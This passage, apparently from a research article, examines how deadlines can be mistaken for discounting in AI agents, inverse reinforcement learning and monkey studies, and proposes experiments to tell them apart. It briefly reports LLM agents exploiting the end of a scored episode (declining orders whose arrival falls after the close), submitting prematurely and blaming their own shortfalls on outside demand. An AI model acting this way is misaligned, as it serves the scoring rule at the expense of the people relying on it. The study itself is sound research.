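These experiments changed the agent's text and hidden states but not its budget, so "pressure" here need not mean a shortage of time. "Late-stage" means close to the agent's own decision to submit, which may not be close to any limit. A checklist helped without any extra time, which suggests that some agents had lost track of the remaining work. To test for a deadline effect, an experimenter could give the agent the same task with different budgets and see whether the probe's score rises as the budget shrinks.

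The study also provides little evidence about time preference, because it does not show that submitting early brought the agent a reward sooner. Chen and colleagues do not claim a complete causal explanation of premature submission. They list earlier planning mistakes, missing evidence, lost context, tool errors and the incentives of particular benchmarks as other possible causes.

### Making the end of the quarter count

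Designers can reduce the rewards for deadline behaviour by adding an end value. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) built one into SMB Bench, a simulation in which an agent buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler over 90 days. The wholesaler sells to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurants and caterers. In most of the test quarters, customers who receive less than they ordered gradually order less. The agent can prevent this by letting the simulation buy the missing goods locally, at about two and a half times the wholesale price.

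The agent receives a single score after the last day. If that score counted only cash, the agent would gain by selling off its stock and no longer protecting its customers, because their lost orders would fall after the end. If it counted all stock at the purchase price, a crate that was bound to rot would be worth as much as the money spent on it. Bansal and colleagues instead calculate profit as the change in the value of the business:

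profit = revenue − cost of goods sold − waste − compensation for short deliveries − operating costs − lost customer demand

The waste term includes any closing stock that the business is unlikely to sell before it spoils. The last term is a reserve for orders that customers have stopped placing because of earlier shortfalls. It covers the 28 days after the close and counts lost orders at 30% of their price. If a restaurant's orders had shrunk by $40 a day, the charge would be about 0.3 × 40 × 28 = $336. Neglecting customers in the final weeks therefore now lowers an agent's score.

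One training run shows the effect of the stock rule. Starting from Day 80 of an earlier quarter, the agent ordered almost 3.5 tonnes of produce in the last five days and lost $808 on stock it could not sell. It made a profit of $6,276, less than the original run's $6,576. Two other attempts from the same starting point lost $50 or less on unsold stock and made more profit than the original run.

The end value doesn't remove the deadline altogether. Goods that arrive after the close add nothing to the score, and customer losses more than 28 days after the close don't count against it. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model trained on the benchmark, wrote in its notebook for the last day, "NO BUY (d90+ arrivals worthless at close)". This was right under the scoring rules, but it would have left a real wholesaler short of stock the next morning. Training encouraged the habit, since each practice run began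 between Day 60 and Day 85 and continued to the close, and the runs that earned more also tended to order less in the last five days.

SMB Bench also shows short-sighted behaviour that the deadline can't explain. Bansal and colleagues examined nine models over 323 quarters in which short deliveries drove customers away. The agent wrote down that its own shortfalls were the cause in only 69 of those quarters, and in only 12 of those 69 it also protected all six customers within three mornings. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed falling orders on outside demand on Day 33, with 56 days still to go, and didn't begin protecting customers until Day 71.

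An agent that appears to care little about the future may have misunderstood what was happening. Other agents understood but did not act accordingly. In 107 of 136 cases where a model wrote down a demand forecast, it stocked less than 60% of that amount. These failures are not evidence of a time preference, since the agents often recommended in their own notes the investment they failed to make.

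### Training, imitation or prompting

A language model may hurry near a limit because its training rewarded only work finished within a length limit. Under such training, a model that can't see the limit would learn to be brief in general, while one that can estimate its remaining budget could learn to wrap up only near the end. Cognition found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran many tool calls at once early in its context window and grew more cautious later, which suggested to them that it had been trained to anticipate how much text its calls would produce.

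The improvement Cognition reported after enlarging the context window is some evidence that the model was responding to how much of the window appeared to be left. If it had only learned to wrap up after a certain number of tokens, a larger window would have changed nothing. Brief answers alone would be weaker evidence of a length limit, because discounting in training can also produce them.

The agents may also be imitating people. Language models learn from human writing, and Sehgal and colleagues cite experiments in which human negotiators made more concessions and reached more agreements near deadlines. A model could reproduce that pattern without working out what it can still achieve. The urgency note may have worked for this reason, since it gave no information about how much time was left. But the agents may equally have been obeying the note, which included an instruction to act with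 urgency. A better test would be a task in which the best plan is to wait until the last step, like the Last Moment problem. A model that only imitates human haste should act too early there, while one that calculates should wait.

A third explanation is that a limit stated once, many messages ago, influences the model less than one it has just read. The test that repeated the total limit gives a rough estimate of this effect. For GPT-4.1, repetition raised the share of deals by 7 percentage points and the countdown raised it by 28. For GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the gains were about 4 and 21 points, and for GPT-5-mini, repetition did not help. Repetition therefore accounts for at most about a quarter of the countdown's effect, although a number that changes every turn may also attract more attention than one that stays the same.

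Finally, a model may work out what it can still gain in the time left, as the time-aware robots in effect learned to do. The notebook entry about worthless deliveries is the clearest example. But what a model writes is an unreliable guide to why it acts. Bansal and colleagues examined 91 decisions in which GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had recorded in their notebooks why they were holding back orders. The reason was missing from the developer's summaries of the models' reasoning in every case. Changing the limit, or what the agent can learn about it, is a more reliable way to test whether the limit caused the behaviour.

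## How choices near a deadline are misread as discounting

An observer who cannot change an agent's time limit has to work from its choices alone. A common way to estimate a discount factor from those choices is to assume a model of how the agent values later rewards, then find the discount factor that fits best. If the assumed model has no deadline, the estimate can be badly wrong even when the model fits every choice.

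### From choices to a discount factor

Suppose the observer offers an agent machines at various prices, always at the same point in an episode. As in the investment example, each machine adds 0.1 to the agent's reward on every later step. The agent buys at prices up to 0.85 and refuses at 0.95 and above, so it is roughly indifferent at 0.90, which is nine times what the machine adds per step.

The observer then assumes that the agent has unlimited time. Write δ̂ for the apparent discount factor, the one the observer infers. Under this assumption a machine is worth

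V = 0.1 × (δ̂ + δ̂² + δ̂³ + …) = 0.1 × δ̂/(1 − δ̂).

The model also needs a rule that links values to choices, because real agents don't always take the better option. Under a widely used rule, Boltzmann rationality, the better option is more likely but not certain:

P(buy) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(V − price)))

With a large β the agent almost always takes the better option, and with a β near 0 it chooses almost at random.

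Finally, the observer finds the values of δ̂ and β that make the recorded choices most probable. The agent switches at a price of about 0.90, so V must be about 0.90. That requires δ̂/(1 − δ̂) = 9, so the observer reports a discount factor of 0.90.

But the agent may not discount at all. If nine steps remained when the offers came, each machine would have produced 0.9 in total, and an agent with δ = 1 would have made the same choices. Checking the fit would not reveal the mistake, because the discounting model accounts for every choice.

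### A formula for the apparent discount factor

The following formula is our own derivation, not a published result. Let a machine cost c and add g to the reward on each later step. With h steps left after the present one, an agent that does not discount is indifferent when g × h = c, which means that c/g = h. The observer who assumes unlimited time solves δ̂/(1 − δ̂) = c/g for the same machine and gets

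δ̂/(1 − δ̂) = h, so δ̂ = h/(h + 1).

The same undiscounting agent therefore appears to have a discount factor of 0.99 with 99 steps left after the present one, 0.90 with nine and 0.50 with one. Its apparent effective horizon, 1/(1 − δ̂), is h + 1, the number of steps left counting the present one, so the observer's estimate reflects the deadline rather than any discounting by the agent.

If the agent also discounts, each unit of gain per step is worth δ + δ² + … + δʰ to it. Setting δ̂/(1 − δ̂) equal to that sum gives the general formula:

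δ̂ = δ(1 − δʰ)/(1 − δʰ⁺¹)

| True discount factor (δ) | 1 step left | 5 steps left | 20 steps left | 100 steps left | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The deadline limits how patient any agent can appear. With five steps left, no agent can score above 5/6 (about 0.83), however little it discounts. The error is largest for patient agents because they give more weight to the rewards the deadline cuts off.

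The formula holds for investments with a steady return, but other offers to the same agent can give quite different estimates. With four steps left, an agent that does not discount would take 1 unit now over 1,000 units in five steps, because the episode would end first. An observer who assumed unlimited time would put δ̂ below 0.26. The same agent would wait four steps for 1.01 units rather than take 1 now, which would lead the observer to put δ̂ above 0.99.

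### A patient agent that ranks below an impatient one

Even an observer who only wants to know which of two agents is more patient can get the answer backwards. Suppose agent A has a δ of 0.99 and five steps left, while agent B has a δ of 0.90 and 100 steps left. The formula gives an apparent discount factor of 0.83 for A and 0.90 for B.

Agent A discounts far less than agent B, but it refuses investments that B accepts. A buys a machine only if the price is less than about 4.85 times the gain per step, while B will pay up to about nine times that gain. Ranking the agents' patience by the highest price each will pay gives the wrong order when A has nine or fewer steps left, and the right order when it has ten or more.

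Agents that face the same deadline still appear in the correct order of patience, because for a given h the apparent discount factor rises with the true one. But the gap between them can shrink a lot. With five steps left, true discount factors of 0.99 and 0.90 appear as 0.83 and 0.79, a difference that a little noise in the choices could hide. Two language-model agents with different turn limits, or different estimates of how much context they have left, are like A and B.

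### Why another discount curve does not help

The same error arises if the observer uses no exponential or other formula and just counts how often each agent invests. Suppose both agents see twelve machines, priced at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on up to 11.5 times their gain per step. A buys the five cheapest and B buys the nine cheapest, so any measure that gives a higher score for accepting more delay will rank B as more patient. With no time limit, A would buy all twelve and B would still buy nine.

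The weights of a hyperbolic curve shrink so slowly that their sum, 1/(1 + k) + 1/(1 + 2k) + 1/(1 + 3k) + …, has no finite limit. An agent that discounted hyperbolically and had unlimited time would therefore buy a machine at any price, so a single refusal contradicts the model, whatever the value of k.

The observer could also try a cut-off curve, which gives full weight to rewards up to n steps away and none to later ones. With n = h, this curve describes an undiscounting agent perfectly at one moment, but n then has to shrink by one on every step because the curve is tracking the time left before the deadline.

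### Choices pooled from several deadlines

So far, each agent has made all its choices at the same distance from the deadline. But records of behaviour usually mix choices from different points in an episode, or from episodes of different lengths. An agent can then appear to change its preferences even though its attitude to delay stays the same.

If the observer estimates the discount factor separately for each part of a 100-step episode, an agent that does not discount seems to lose patience. The estimate falls from 0.99 at the start to 0.90 with nine steps left and 0.50 with one left. An observer who doesn't know about the deadline might look for a cause in the agent, such as fatigue in an animal or a filling context window in a language model.

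If the observer instead fits one discount factor to the whole episode, the agent's change in behavior looks like noise. In the 21-step episode, the agent buys a 1-unit machine on each of the first ten steps and keeps its unit on each of the last eleven. The offer is the same every time, so a model without a deadline must give the same probability of buying on every step. The best-fitting probability is 10/21, or about 48%. The observer would naturally conclude that the agent has a δ̂ of about 0.91 and can hardly tell the two options apart, although it took the best available action on all 21 steps.

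Pooling can even reproduce the hyperbolic pattern seen in people, with impatience about near rewards and patience about distant ones. Suppose an undiscounting agent makes two choices:

| Steps left | Sooner option | Later option | Choice | What unlimited time would imply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 units now | 11 units in 5 steps | sooner | δ̂ below 0.981 |
| 100 | 10 units in 50 steps | 11 units in 55 steps | later | δ̂ above 0.981 |

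No single exponential discount factor fits both choices, but a hyperbolic curve does. The observer would have good statistical grounds for preferring the hyperbolic explanation, although it would be wrong. The agent took the sooner reward in the first case only because the later one would have come two steps after the episode ended.

The shape of the fitted discount curve depends on when in the episode the observer tests each delay. If the observer asks about near rewards early and far ones late, the agent will seem patient about the near rewards and impatient about the far ones, because the episode ends before the far ones arrive.

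### What inverse reinforcement learning assumes about endings

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour. Given a policy or recorded actions, it searches for rewards under which that behaviour would be good. The person or program being observed is usually called the "expert".

Many IRL methods fix the discount factor in advance, so an unnoticed deadline distorts the inferred rewards rather than the discount factor. Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.99 and watches an agent with nine steps left refuse to give up 1 unit of reward for a machine that adds 0.1 per step. With unlimited time, each unit of gain per step would be worth 99 units, so the observer concludes that the machine adds less than 1/99, or about 0.01, per step. The observer underestimates the machine's output about tenfold and has no reason to suspect that time was short.

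Other methods infer the discount factor along with the rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) considers several experts who share the same rewards but plan over different horizons. Its model represents each expert's horizon as a discount factor and adds up rewards over an infinite future, with no separate term for the end of an episode. One of the paper's examples is weaning patients off a ventilator in intensive care, where more aggressive weaning is taken to imply a smaller discount factor. Staff who needed the bed by evening might wean a patient just as aggressively without caring any less about the following week.

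For one widely used family of methods, Yao and colleagues prove that if the discount factor is wrong, either no reward function reproduces the expert's behaviour or exactly one does, apart from an added constant, and it may not be the true one. In their experiments with more than two experts, only a small set of discount factors allowed any reward function to fit, so they conclude that the reward function and discount factor can both be recovered in many applications. That is encouraging if the experts have unlimited time, but a deadline can produce the same behaviour as discounting. If two machine buyers do not discount, and one is always observed with nine steps left and the other with 99, the model can fit their purchases perfectly by treating them as experts with discount factors of 0.90 and 0.99.

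An analyst could add a deadline to this model by including the number of remaining steps in the state and adding a final state that the agent never leaves. The analyst would also need to specify that the final state gives no reward, because otherwise the algorithm would have to infer that.

Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the horizon for a statistical reason. They found that a horizon shorter than the expert's true one often gives better results when data are scarce. A long horizon allows many different policies, and with few observations the algorithm can easily settle on one that fits them by accident. Write δ for the expert's discount factor, γ for the one the algorithm uses, and R_max for the largest possible reward. Their bound on how much worse the learned policy is than the expert's has two parts:

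loss ≤ 2R_max · ε/(1 − γ)² + R_max · (δ − γ)/((1 − δ)(1 − γ))

Here ε falls as the number of observations grows and rises with the number of policies that γ allows. The first part covers errors in the inferred rewards, and the second covers the loss from planning with too short a horizon. If the expert's δ is 0.99, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.90 divides the multiplier on ε by 100 but raises the second part from zero to 90 times R_max. With little data, the lower γ can still give a smaller total.

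The γ that works best in this method is therefore a setting for the algorithm. A low value may mean only that the observer had few demonstrations, and it is weak evidence about the expert's patience or deadline. Xu and colleagues treat discount factor and time horizon as interchangeable because both determine how much future rewards count. Their formal model again has no episode end. Its data are state-action pairs, so the algorithm can learn about remaining time only if the state includes it.

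*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) allows any discount curve that starts at 1 and stays between 0 and 1. One of its examples is the cut-off curve, called "bounded planning". The paper handles endings separately, through a terminal state that the agent reaches according to the rules of the environment. The observer's model includes those rules, so the observer can in principle tell a deadline from a discount curve.

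Most of their results assume that every episode ends within some maximum number of steps, because hyperbolic discounting can otherwise produce infinite totals. Their definition requires this for every policy and starting state, so an agent can never return to an earlier state. If it could, some policy might repeat the same loop forever. A robot that can stand still therefore satisfies the definition only if its state includes a clock. An observer who leaves out the clock has described a different environment, and a more flexible discount curve doesn't restore the missing information about time.

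Skalse and Abate illustrate inconsistent preferences with a gym membership. Buying it gives a reward of −1, exercising on the next step gives −16, and enjoying the benefits one step later gives 30. The agent weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t). At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the agent buys the membership. One step later, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the agent goes home instead of exercising.

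An undiscounting agent could leave the same record if it misjudged its deadline. It buys the membership because the plan is worth 13 in total, then learns that the episode will stop after the next step. Exercising would now lose it 16 and gain it nothing, so it goes home too. It does so because it received new information, whereas the hyperbolic agent changed its ranking of the same outcomes. An undiscounting agent that knows its deadline from the start neither changes its ranking nor receives new information. On the first step, the machine buyer can plan to stop buying with ten steps left, and it later follows that plan.

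### Delays that monkeys leave out

Animal researchers met a similar problem before reinforcement learning researchers did. They usually test patience by offering a choice between a small reward soon and a larger one a few seconds later, over many trials. Blanchard and Hayden (2015) point out in *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task* that such tests often suggest a reward loses about half its value within a few seconds. Evolutionary models make such steep discounting very unlikely.

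Because the choice repeats, an animal that takes the small reward could reach the next trial sooner and earn more overall. Experimenters usually prevent this with a buffer, a wait after the reward that makes every trial equally long. The larger reward then always brings more per second, so an animal that wants as much as possible over the whole session should always choose it, but animals often take the small one.

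Blanchard, Pearson and Hayden (2013), in *Postreward delays and systematic biases in measures of animal temporal discounting*, tested whether monkeys take into account the buffer, which is the delay after a reward. In the standard version of their task, the delay before the reward and the buffer added up to six seconds, and the buffer averaged three. Suppose one option gives 1 unit after one second, with a five-second buffer, and the other gives 2 units after five seconds, with a one-second buffer. The first yields 1/6 of a unit per second and the second yields 2/6. A monkey that ignored the buffers would compare 1 unit per second with 2/5 of a unit per second and take the smaller reward.

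The first experiment compared this task with a version that shuffled the buffers at random between the two options. With an average buffer of three seconds, both options in the example would earn 1/4 of a unit per second. A monkey that had learned which buffer belonged to which option should therefore choose the large reward less often after the shuffling. The monkeys' choices showed no sign that they had learned this.

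In the second experiment, both options ended with the same small extra reward after the buffer. This didn't change which option gave more, but the monkeys chose the larger reward more often. The result supports the explanation that animals learn which delays matter at the time a reward arrives, since normally nothing arrives at the end of the buffer.

The third experiment gave both options the same buffer, which ranged from zero to ten seconds. The longer the buffer, the more patient the monkeys appeared. They acted as though they counted part of the buffer, but always significantly less than its real length.

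Such an error looks like discounting even when the animal doesn't mind waiting. Suppose the animal counts the buffer as w seconds and chooses the option with the highest r/(D + w), where r is the reward and D is the delay before it. Multiplying by w, which is the same for both options, gives r/(1 + D/w), a hyperbolic discount curve with k = 1/w. A reward three seconds away then seems to have lost half its value if the animal counts the buffer as three seconds, and three quarters if it counts only one.

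In a review of such experiments, *Time discounting and time preference in animals*, Hayden (2016) argues that very little evidence supports reading these choices as impulsive. Animals may discount weakly, or even maximise their long-run reward, while failing to count the buffer in full. If so, the standard task may greatly overestimate their discounting. Researchers justify comparing people with animals by pointing to their similar hyperbolic curves, but Hayden adds that the similarity may be a coincidence.

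If a fitted discount curve reflects the task more than the animal, it should predict the animal's choices poorly in other tasks. Blanchard and Hayden gave four rhesus monkeys the standard choice task and a foraging game in which they decided when to leave a food patch. The monkeys were significantly more patient in the foraging game. The discount parameter from the standard task predicted their foraging poorly, and day-to-day changes in a monkey's patience were not correlated between the two tasks. An apparent discount factor fitted to short episodes should likewise predict choices in longer episodes poorly. The machine buyer does not discount, but with nine steps left it seems to have a discount factor of 0.90. That estimate implies that it should refuse a machine that costs 20 times the machine's gain per step, yet it buys one when 99 steps are left.

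### Objections to the animal explanation

Namboodiri, Mihalas and Shuler (2014), in *Rationalizing Decision-Making*, accept that monkeys fail to link buffers to options but doubt that misjudged time fully explains the results of the third experiment. Earlier studies that varied the gap between trials had not found such a clear effect on discounting. Animals also time intervals of this length quite accurately in other tasks, so such a large error is surprising.

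In their theory, animals maximise their reward rate over a stretch of past time plus the wait ahead. If an animal has earned nothing during that stretch, its discount curve is 1/(1 + t/P), where t is the delay and P is the length of the stretch. An animal that has spent longer in a place should then be more willing to wait. A deadline has the opposite effect on an agent that does not discount, which appears less patient the longer it has been in an episode.

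*Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* offers another reason for the underestimate. In its model, animals time an interval more precisely when they have more control over the outcome, and they have little control once they have received the reward. The model reproduces the underestimated buffers without assuming that animals are generally poor at timing.

*Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* more directly challenges the idea that animals completely ignore delays after a reward. Its eight rats responded when that delay was 12 seconds instead of three. This result fits better with the third monkey experiment, in which longer buffers also changed behaviour, than with the first, in which the monkeys had to learn a different buffer for each option. The rats also showed similar biases in foraging and standard choice tasks, so the difference between the two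 may not hold for every species or design.

### How far the comparison with deadlines goes

In both cases, the fitted discount curve reflects the task's timing rather than a dislike of delay, but the mistake behind it is different. The monkeys earn less than they could because they don't account for part of the trial. A time-aware agent that stops investing near a deadline is earning as much as it can, and the mistake is made by the observer, who doesn't account for the deadline. Agents that can't see their clock, or misjudge it, are more like the monkeys.

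A buffer delays the next trial but still lets the monkey receive the reward it chose and earn more later, whereas a deadline removes the later reward altogether. A neglected buffer therefore produces a smooth discount curve, while a known deadline produces a sharp cut-off that looks smooth only when the observer pools choices from different points in the episode.

Showing the missing time has different effects in different settings. Namboodiri and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment by Pearson and colleagues in which the length of a bar on a screen represented a whole trial, including the buffer, and a line across the bar marked when the reward would come. Once a monkey had chosen, the bar shrank as time passed. With this display, the monkeys chose the larger, later reward more often. In the negotiations that Sehgal and colleagues studied, a countdown made language models more willing to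 accept the current offer. The monkeys could see from the bar that taking the small reward would not bring the next trial any sooner, while the negotiators could tell from the countdown that they might not get another offer.

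## Experiments that tell a deadline from a time preference

An experimenter who controls an agent's environment can change the deadline, what the agent can learn about it, or the episodes the agent trains in, and see whether the agent's choice between an earlier and a later reward changes. At least some of these changes should alter the choice if it comes from the deadline, but none should if it comes from a time preference, as long as the delays to both rewards stay the same.

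Three agents face the same fork as before, where each can have 1 unit now or 3 units in five steps. The discounter has a δ of 0.7. The clock reader doesn't discount, sees how many steps remain, and was trained on episodes of many lengths. The short-trained agent has no clock. Its designer set γ to 1 and trained it on full returns in six-step episodes, in which it could be at the fork or anywhere in the corridor on any step.

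| Steps in the test episode, counting the present one | Discounter | Clock reader | Short-trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | takes 1 | takes 1 | takes 1 |
| 6 | takes 1 | takes 3 | takes 1 |
| 50 | takes 1 | takes 3 | takes 1 |
| 500 | takes 1 | takes 3 | takes 1 |

The large reward arrives on the sixth step, so the clock reader switches to it when the episode has at least six steps. The discounter values it at about 0.50 regardless of episode length. The short-trained agent also values it at 0.50, because it learned to weight the reward by 1/6, the full-return weight for a five-step delay in a six-step episode.

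Changing the length of the training episodes can distinguish the agent that discounts future rewards from the one trained on short episodes, but moving the test deadline can't. The next table gives the predictions for seven tests, with arrows from the choice before a change to the choice after it.

| Test | Discounter | Clock reader | Short-trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengthen the test episode from 4 steps to 50 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 3 | 1 → 1 |
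| Offer both rewards early in a 500-step episode, with nothing else to earn | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| In a 4-step episode, deliver the 3 on its original date even though the episode is over | 1 → 1 | 1 → 3 | 1 → 1 |
| In a 50-step episode, make the clock read 4 | 1 → 1 | 3 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Let the episode run past the limit used in training | no change at the old limit | takes 1 just before the old limit | no change at the old limit |
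| Offer the fork on step 46 of 50, then replace the fixed end by a random one with the same mean | 1 → 1 | 1 → 3 | 1 → 1 |
| Retrain in 50-step episodes and offer the fork early | 1 → 1 | 3 → 3 | 1 → 3 |

### Moving the deadline

In the first test, the experimenter makes the same offer, with the same amounts and delays, in episodes of different lengths. A switch from the 1-unit reward to the 3-unit reward shows that the deadline mattered, but it doesn't show that the agent gives full weight to later rewards, because an agent with a δ of 0.9 also switches at six steps. A smaller later reward can put a tighter lower bound on δ. If the agent will wait five steps for 1.05 units when it has plenty of time, its δ must be above 0.99.

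An agent may also misread a deadline that it did not encounter in training. Pardo and colleagues gave their time-aware agents the remaining time as a number scaled from −1 to 1. Suppose an agent trains only on 50-step episodes, and the experimenter then tests it on a 500-step episode with the same scale stretched to fit. With 40 steps left, the agent gets the input that meant four steps left in training, so it takes the small reward. This choice would look like impatience, but the stretched scale would have caused it.

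Moving the deadline can also change other things. In Sehgal and colleagues' negotiations, longer limits made agents more willing to accept an offer of a given value. Compared with a 240-second limit, the odds of acceptance were 3.4 times as high at 300 seconds and 5.0 times as high at 360. If less time simply made agents readier to accept, the odds should have fallen as the limit grew. But negotiators with more time can also exchange more proposals, so an offer under a long limit may come at a different stage of the talks. Testing a lone agent at a fork avoids this problem because there are no proposals to exchange.

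### Rewards well before the deadline

A more direct test for a time preference makes the deadline irrelevant. The experimenter offers both rewards early in a long episode and ensures that the agent can earn nothing else, whichever it takes. If the agent still prefers the reward of 1, the current episode's deadline is not the reason.

The condition about other earnings is needed because, if the robot could return to the fork as soon as it had taken the small coin, it could collect 6 units in six steps, against 3 from one trip down the corridor. Taking small coins would then be the better plan even for an agent that doesn't discount at all.

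*The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making* derives the discount curve that such an agent appears to have when it maximises its long-run reward per unit of time. Suppose it can pursue a reward r that takes time t to collect. Between pursuits it spends a time t_out, during which it earns ρ per unit of time. The apparent weight of the reward is

(1 − ρt/r)/(1 + t/t_out).

If the agent earns nothing between pursuits, its apparent discount curve is hyperbolic with k = 1/t_out, where t_out is the number of steps between pursuits. If t_out is five, a reward five steps away appears to lose half its value.

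People face the same trade-off when an experiment has a fixed total length. In *Humans Can Adopt Optimal Discounting Strategy under Real-Time Constraints*, Schweighofer, Shishida and colleagues (2006) gave people repeated choices between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one, and each choice affected how much time was left for later trials. According to *Adaptive intertemporal preferences in foraging-style environments*, the participants' choices were close to optimal and did not follow a hyperbolic curve. Choosing the smaller reward in such a task doesn't by itself show impatience, because the participant may earn more in the time saved.

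Adding a wait after the smaller reward removes its time advantage only if the agent takes the wait into account. The rats in *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* responded to such waits, but the monkeys that Blanchard and colleagues tested did not fully account for them. It is safer to make one offer per episode, with nothing after it. Even then, an agent may keep saving steps if it always had other uses for its time during training.

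### Paying out pending rewards

Another test keeps the deadline but stops it from cancelling rewards. The agent can act only until the episode stops, and the experimenter then delivers any reward the agent has already secured, so the end value is known exactly. The clock reader no longer loses anything by choosing the reward of 3 in a four-step episode, so it switches to that choice.

If the experimenter delivers the reward of 3 on the last of the four steps, it arrives after three steps instead of five. The discounter then values it at 3 × 0.7³ ≈ 1.03 and also takes it. Someone who didn't notice the shorter delay would conclude that the discounter had been responding to a deadline. To avoid this, the environment should keep running for two more steps, during which the agent can't act, and deliver the reward at its original time.

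The test suits rewards that need only time to arrive, such as the output of a machine the agent has bought. If a reward needs further work, a payout encourages the agent to start jobs it could never finish. For example, a robot could turn right, stand still in the corridor, and collect the reward of 3 anyway. The agent also has to learn the new rule or be told about it, so its first few choices after the change may only show what it learned under the old one.

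### Showing, hiding or falsifying the clock

The clock tests change the time shown to the agent but not the actual deadline. If the clock shows 4 steps left in a 50-step episode, an agent that relies on the clock takes the reward of 1, although it has time to reach the 3. If the clock shows 50 steps left in a four-step episode, the agent heads for the 3 and gets nothing. The second mistake is particularly good evidence that the agent relies on the clock, because a steep discounter would take the 1 in both tests, and an agent that knew the actual deadline would not head for the 3.

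Setting the clock input to 0 can give the agent a false time instead of hiding the clock. On Pardo and colleagues' scale from −1 to 1, for example, 0 means that half the episode has passed. An agent can cope with a missing clock only if it sometimes trained without one, preferably with a separate input that marks the clock as absent. Even without a clock, it may infer the time from its position or by counting its steps. If the agent keeps learning during a test with a false clock, it may learn to ignore the clock because the readings keep contradicting these clues.

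A countdown can also remind a language model to hurry, so an experimenter needs a comparison message that mentions the deadline without giving the time left.

*Explicit information reduces discounting behavior in monkeys* (Pearson, Hayden and Platt, 2010) reports the shrinking-bar experiment mentioned earlier, which is an animal version of showing the clock. Two rhesus monkeys chose between a smaller juice reward soon and a larger one a few seconds later. In the standard version, the bar showed only the delay before the reward, and the screen then went blank. In the other versions, the bar also showed the wait after the reward.

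Pearson and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to the monkeys' choices. In the standard version of the task, the discount rate k was 0.48 per second for one monkey and 0.22 for the other, so a reward lost half its value in about two to five seconds. When the bar showed the whole trial, a reward took around 10 to 20 seconds to lose half its value. The monkeys chose the larger reward more often even though their delays were slightly longer on average, a change that a fixed dislike of delay would not produce.

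The monkeys first learned the standard version, then had sessions that alternated between the two versions in blocks of about 200 trials. The extra information made no difference in these mixed sessions. Measured discounting fell only when every session showed the whole trial, and it rose again when the monkeys went back to the standard version. Pearson and colleagues infer that the information affected how the monkeys learned to connect waits with earlier choices, and that having it on a given trial wasn't enough.

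The experiment had only two monkeys, and a wait after a reward isn't a deadline. But the mixed sessions suggest that an experimenter who switches a clock on and off within one short session may find no effect in a learned agent that would respond to the clock after more practice.

### Running past the training limit

An agent may react to the deadline from its training even when the test has none. To check for this, the experimenter removes the limit and offers the fork at regular intervals, before and after the step where training episodes ended. An agent that counts steps should start taking the reward of 1 shortly before the old limit, while the discounter and the short-trained agent should not change their choices at that point. Pardo and colleagues' Hopper robot, which lunged just before its time limit, is an obvious candidate for this test.

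The behavior of an agent that observes a clock is hard to predict past its original time limit, because the clock then shows values that never occurred in training. If the agent fails to handle these unfamiliar values, the failure can look like a change in patience.

*Tape* (2026) illustrates the problem using tasks based on cellular automata, patterns of cells that change according to fixed rules. It trained agents with a horizon of 32 steps and tested them at 64. Success rates fell by about 4 to 6% of their original value under familiar rules and about 14 to 15% under new ones. The paper interprets the drop as a sign that the agents had learned strategies tied to the training horizon. That may be right, but no agent solved more than about 8% of the tasks at either horizon, and none had to choose between a sooner and a later reward.

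A language-model experiment in *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) comes closer. An agent trained with at most five steps per task often stopped early in evaluation, although it could have continued for much longer. A habit learned from short training episodes should produce this behavior, but so could overfitting, since the same agent learned quickly at first and then got worse with more training. Offering the agent a choice like the fork would help, because stopping early may not reflect any valuation of waiting.

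### A random end with the same average length

When every episode ends at 50 steps, the clock reader chooses the reward of 1 on each of the last five steps because the 3 would arrive too late. If the episode instead has a 1 in 50 chance of stopping after every step, the mean length is still 50, but the expected time remaining is the same at every step. The 3 then arrives with probability 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90 whenever it is offered, so its expected value is about 2.71 and the clock reader always chooses it, with no switch near the end. The discounter's choices stay the same.

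The agent needs practice with the new rule before the test. If it has learned to count to 50, it will probably keep taking the reward of 1 around step 46 until it learns that episodes no longer always end at step 50.

The test fails if the mean episode length is too short, because a constant chance of stopping has the same effect as a discount factor. With a mean of four steps, the reward of 3 is worth 3 × 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.71 to an agent that does not discount, so it takes the reward of 1 on every step, as the discounting agent does. With a mean of six, an agent with a δ of 0.9 also takes the 1 on every step, although it would take the 3 at the start of a fixed six-step episode.

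Random ends in training can also lead an agent to choose differently from one trained with a fixed end, even though their episodes have the same average length. If the short-trained agent had been trained with a random end and a mean of six steps, it would have weighted the 3 by (5/6)⁵ ≈ 0.40 instead of 0.17. The 3 would then have been worth 1.21, and the agent would have taken it. This is because some random episodes are long enough to collect the 3 from the fork with many steps to spare, whereas fixed six-step episodes never are.

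### Retraining

Only a change in training makes the short-trained agent take the 3. The table shows what agents without a clock learn from full returns in episodes of different lengths, assuming each agent is equally likely to reach the fork at any step.

| Steps per training episode | Value of the 3 with γ = 1 | Choice | Value of the 3 with γ = 0.7 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | takes 1 | 0 | takes 1 |
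| 6 | 0.50 | takes 1 | 0.08 | takes 1 |
| 50 | 2.70 | takes 3 | 0.45 | takes 1 |
| 500 | 2.97 | takes 3 | 0.50 | takes 1 |

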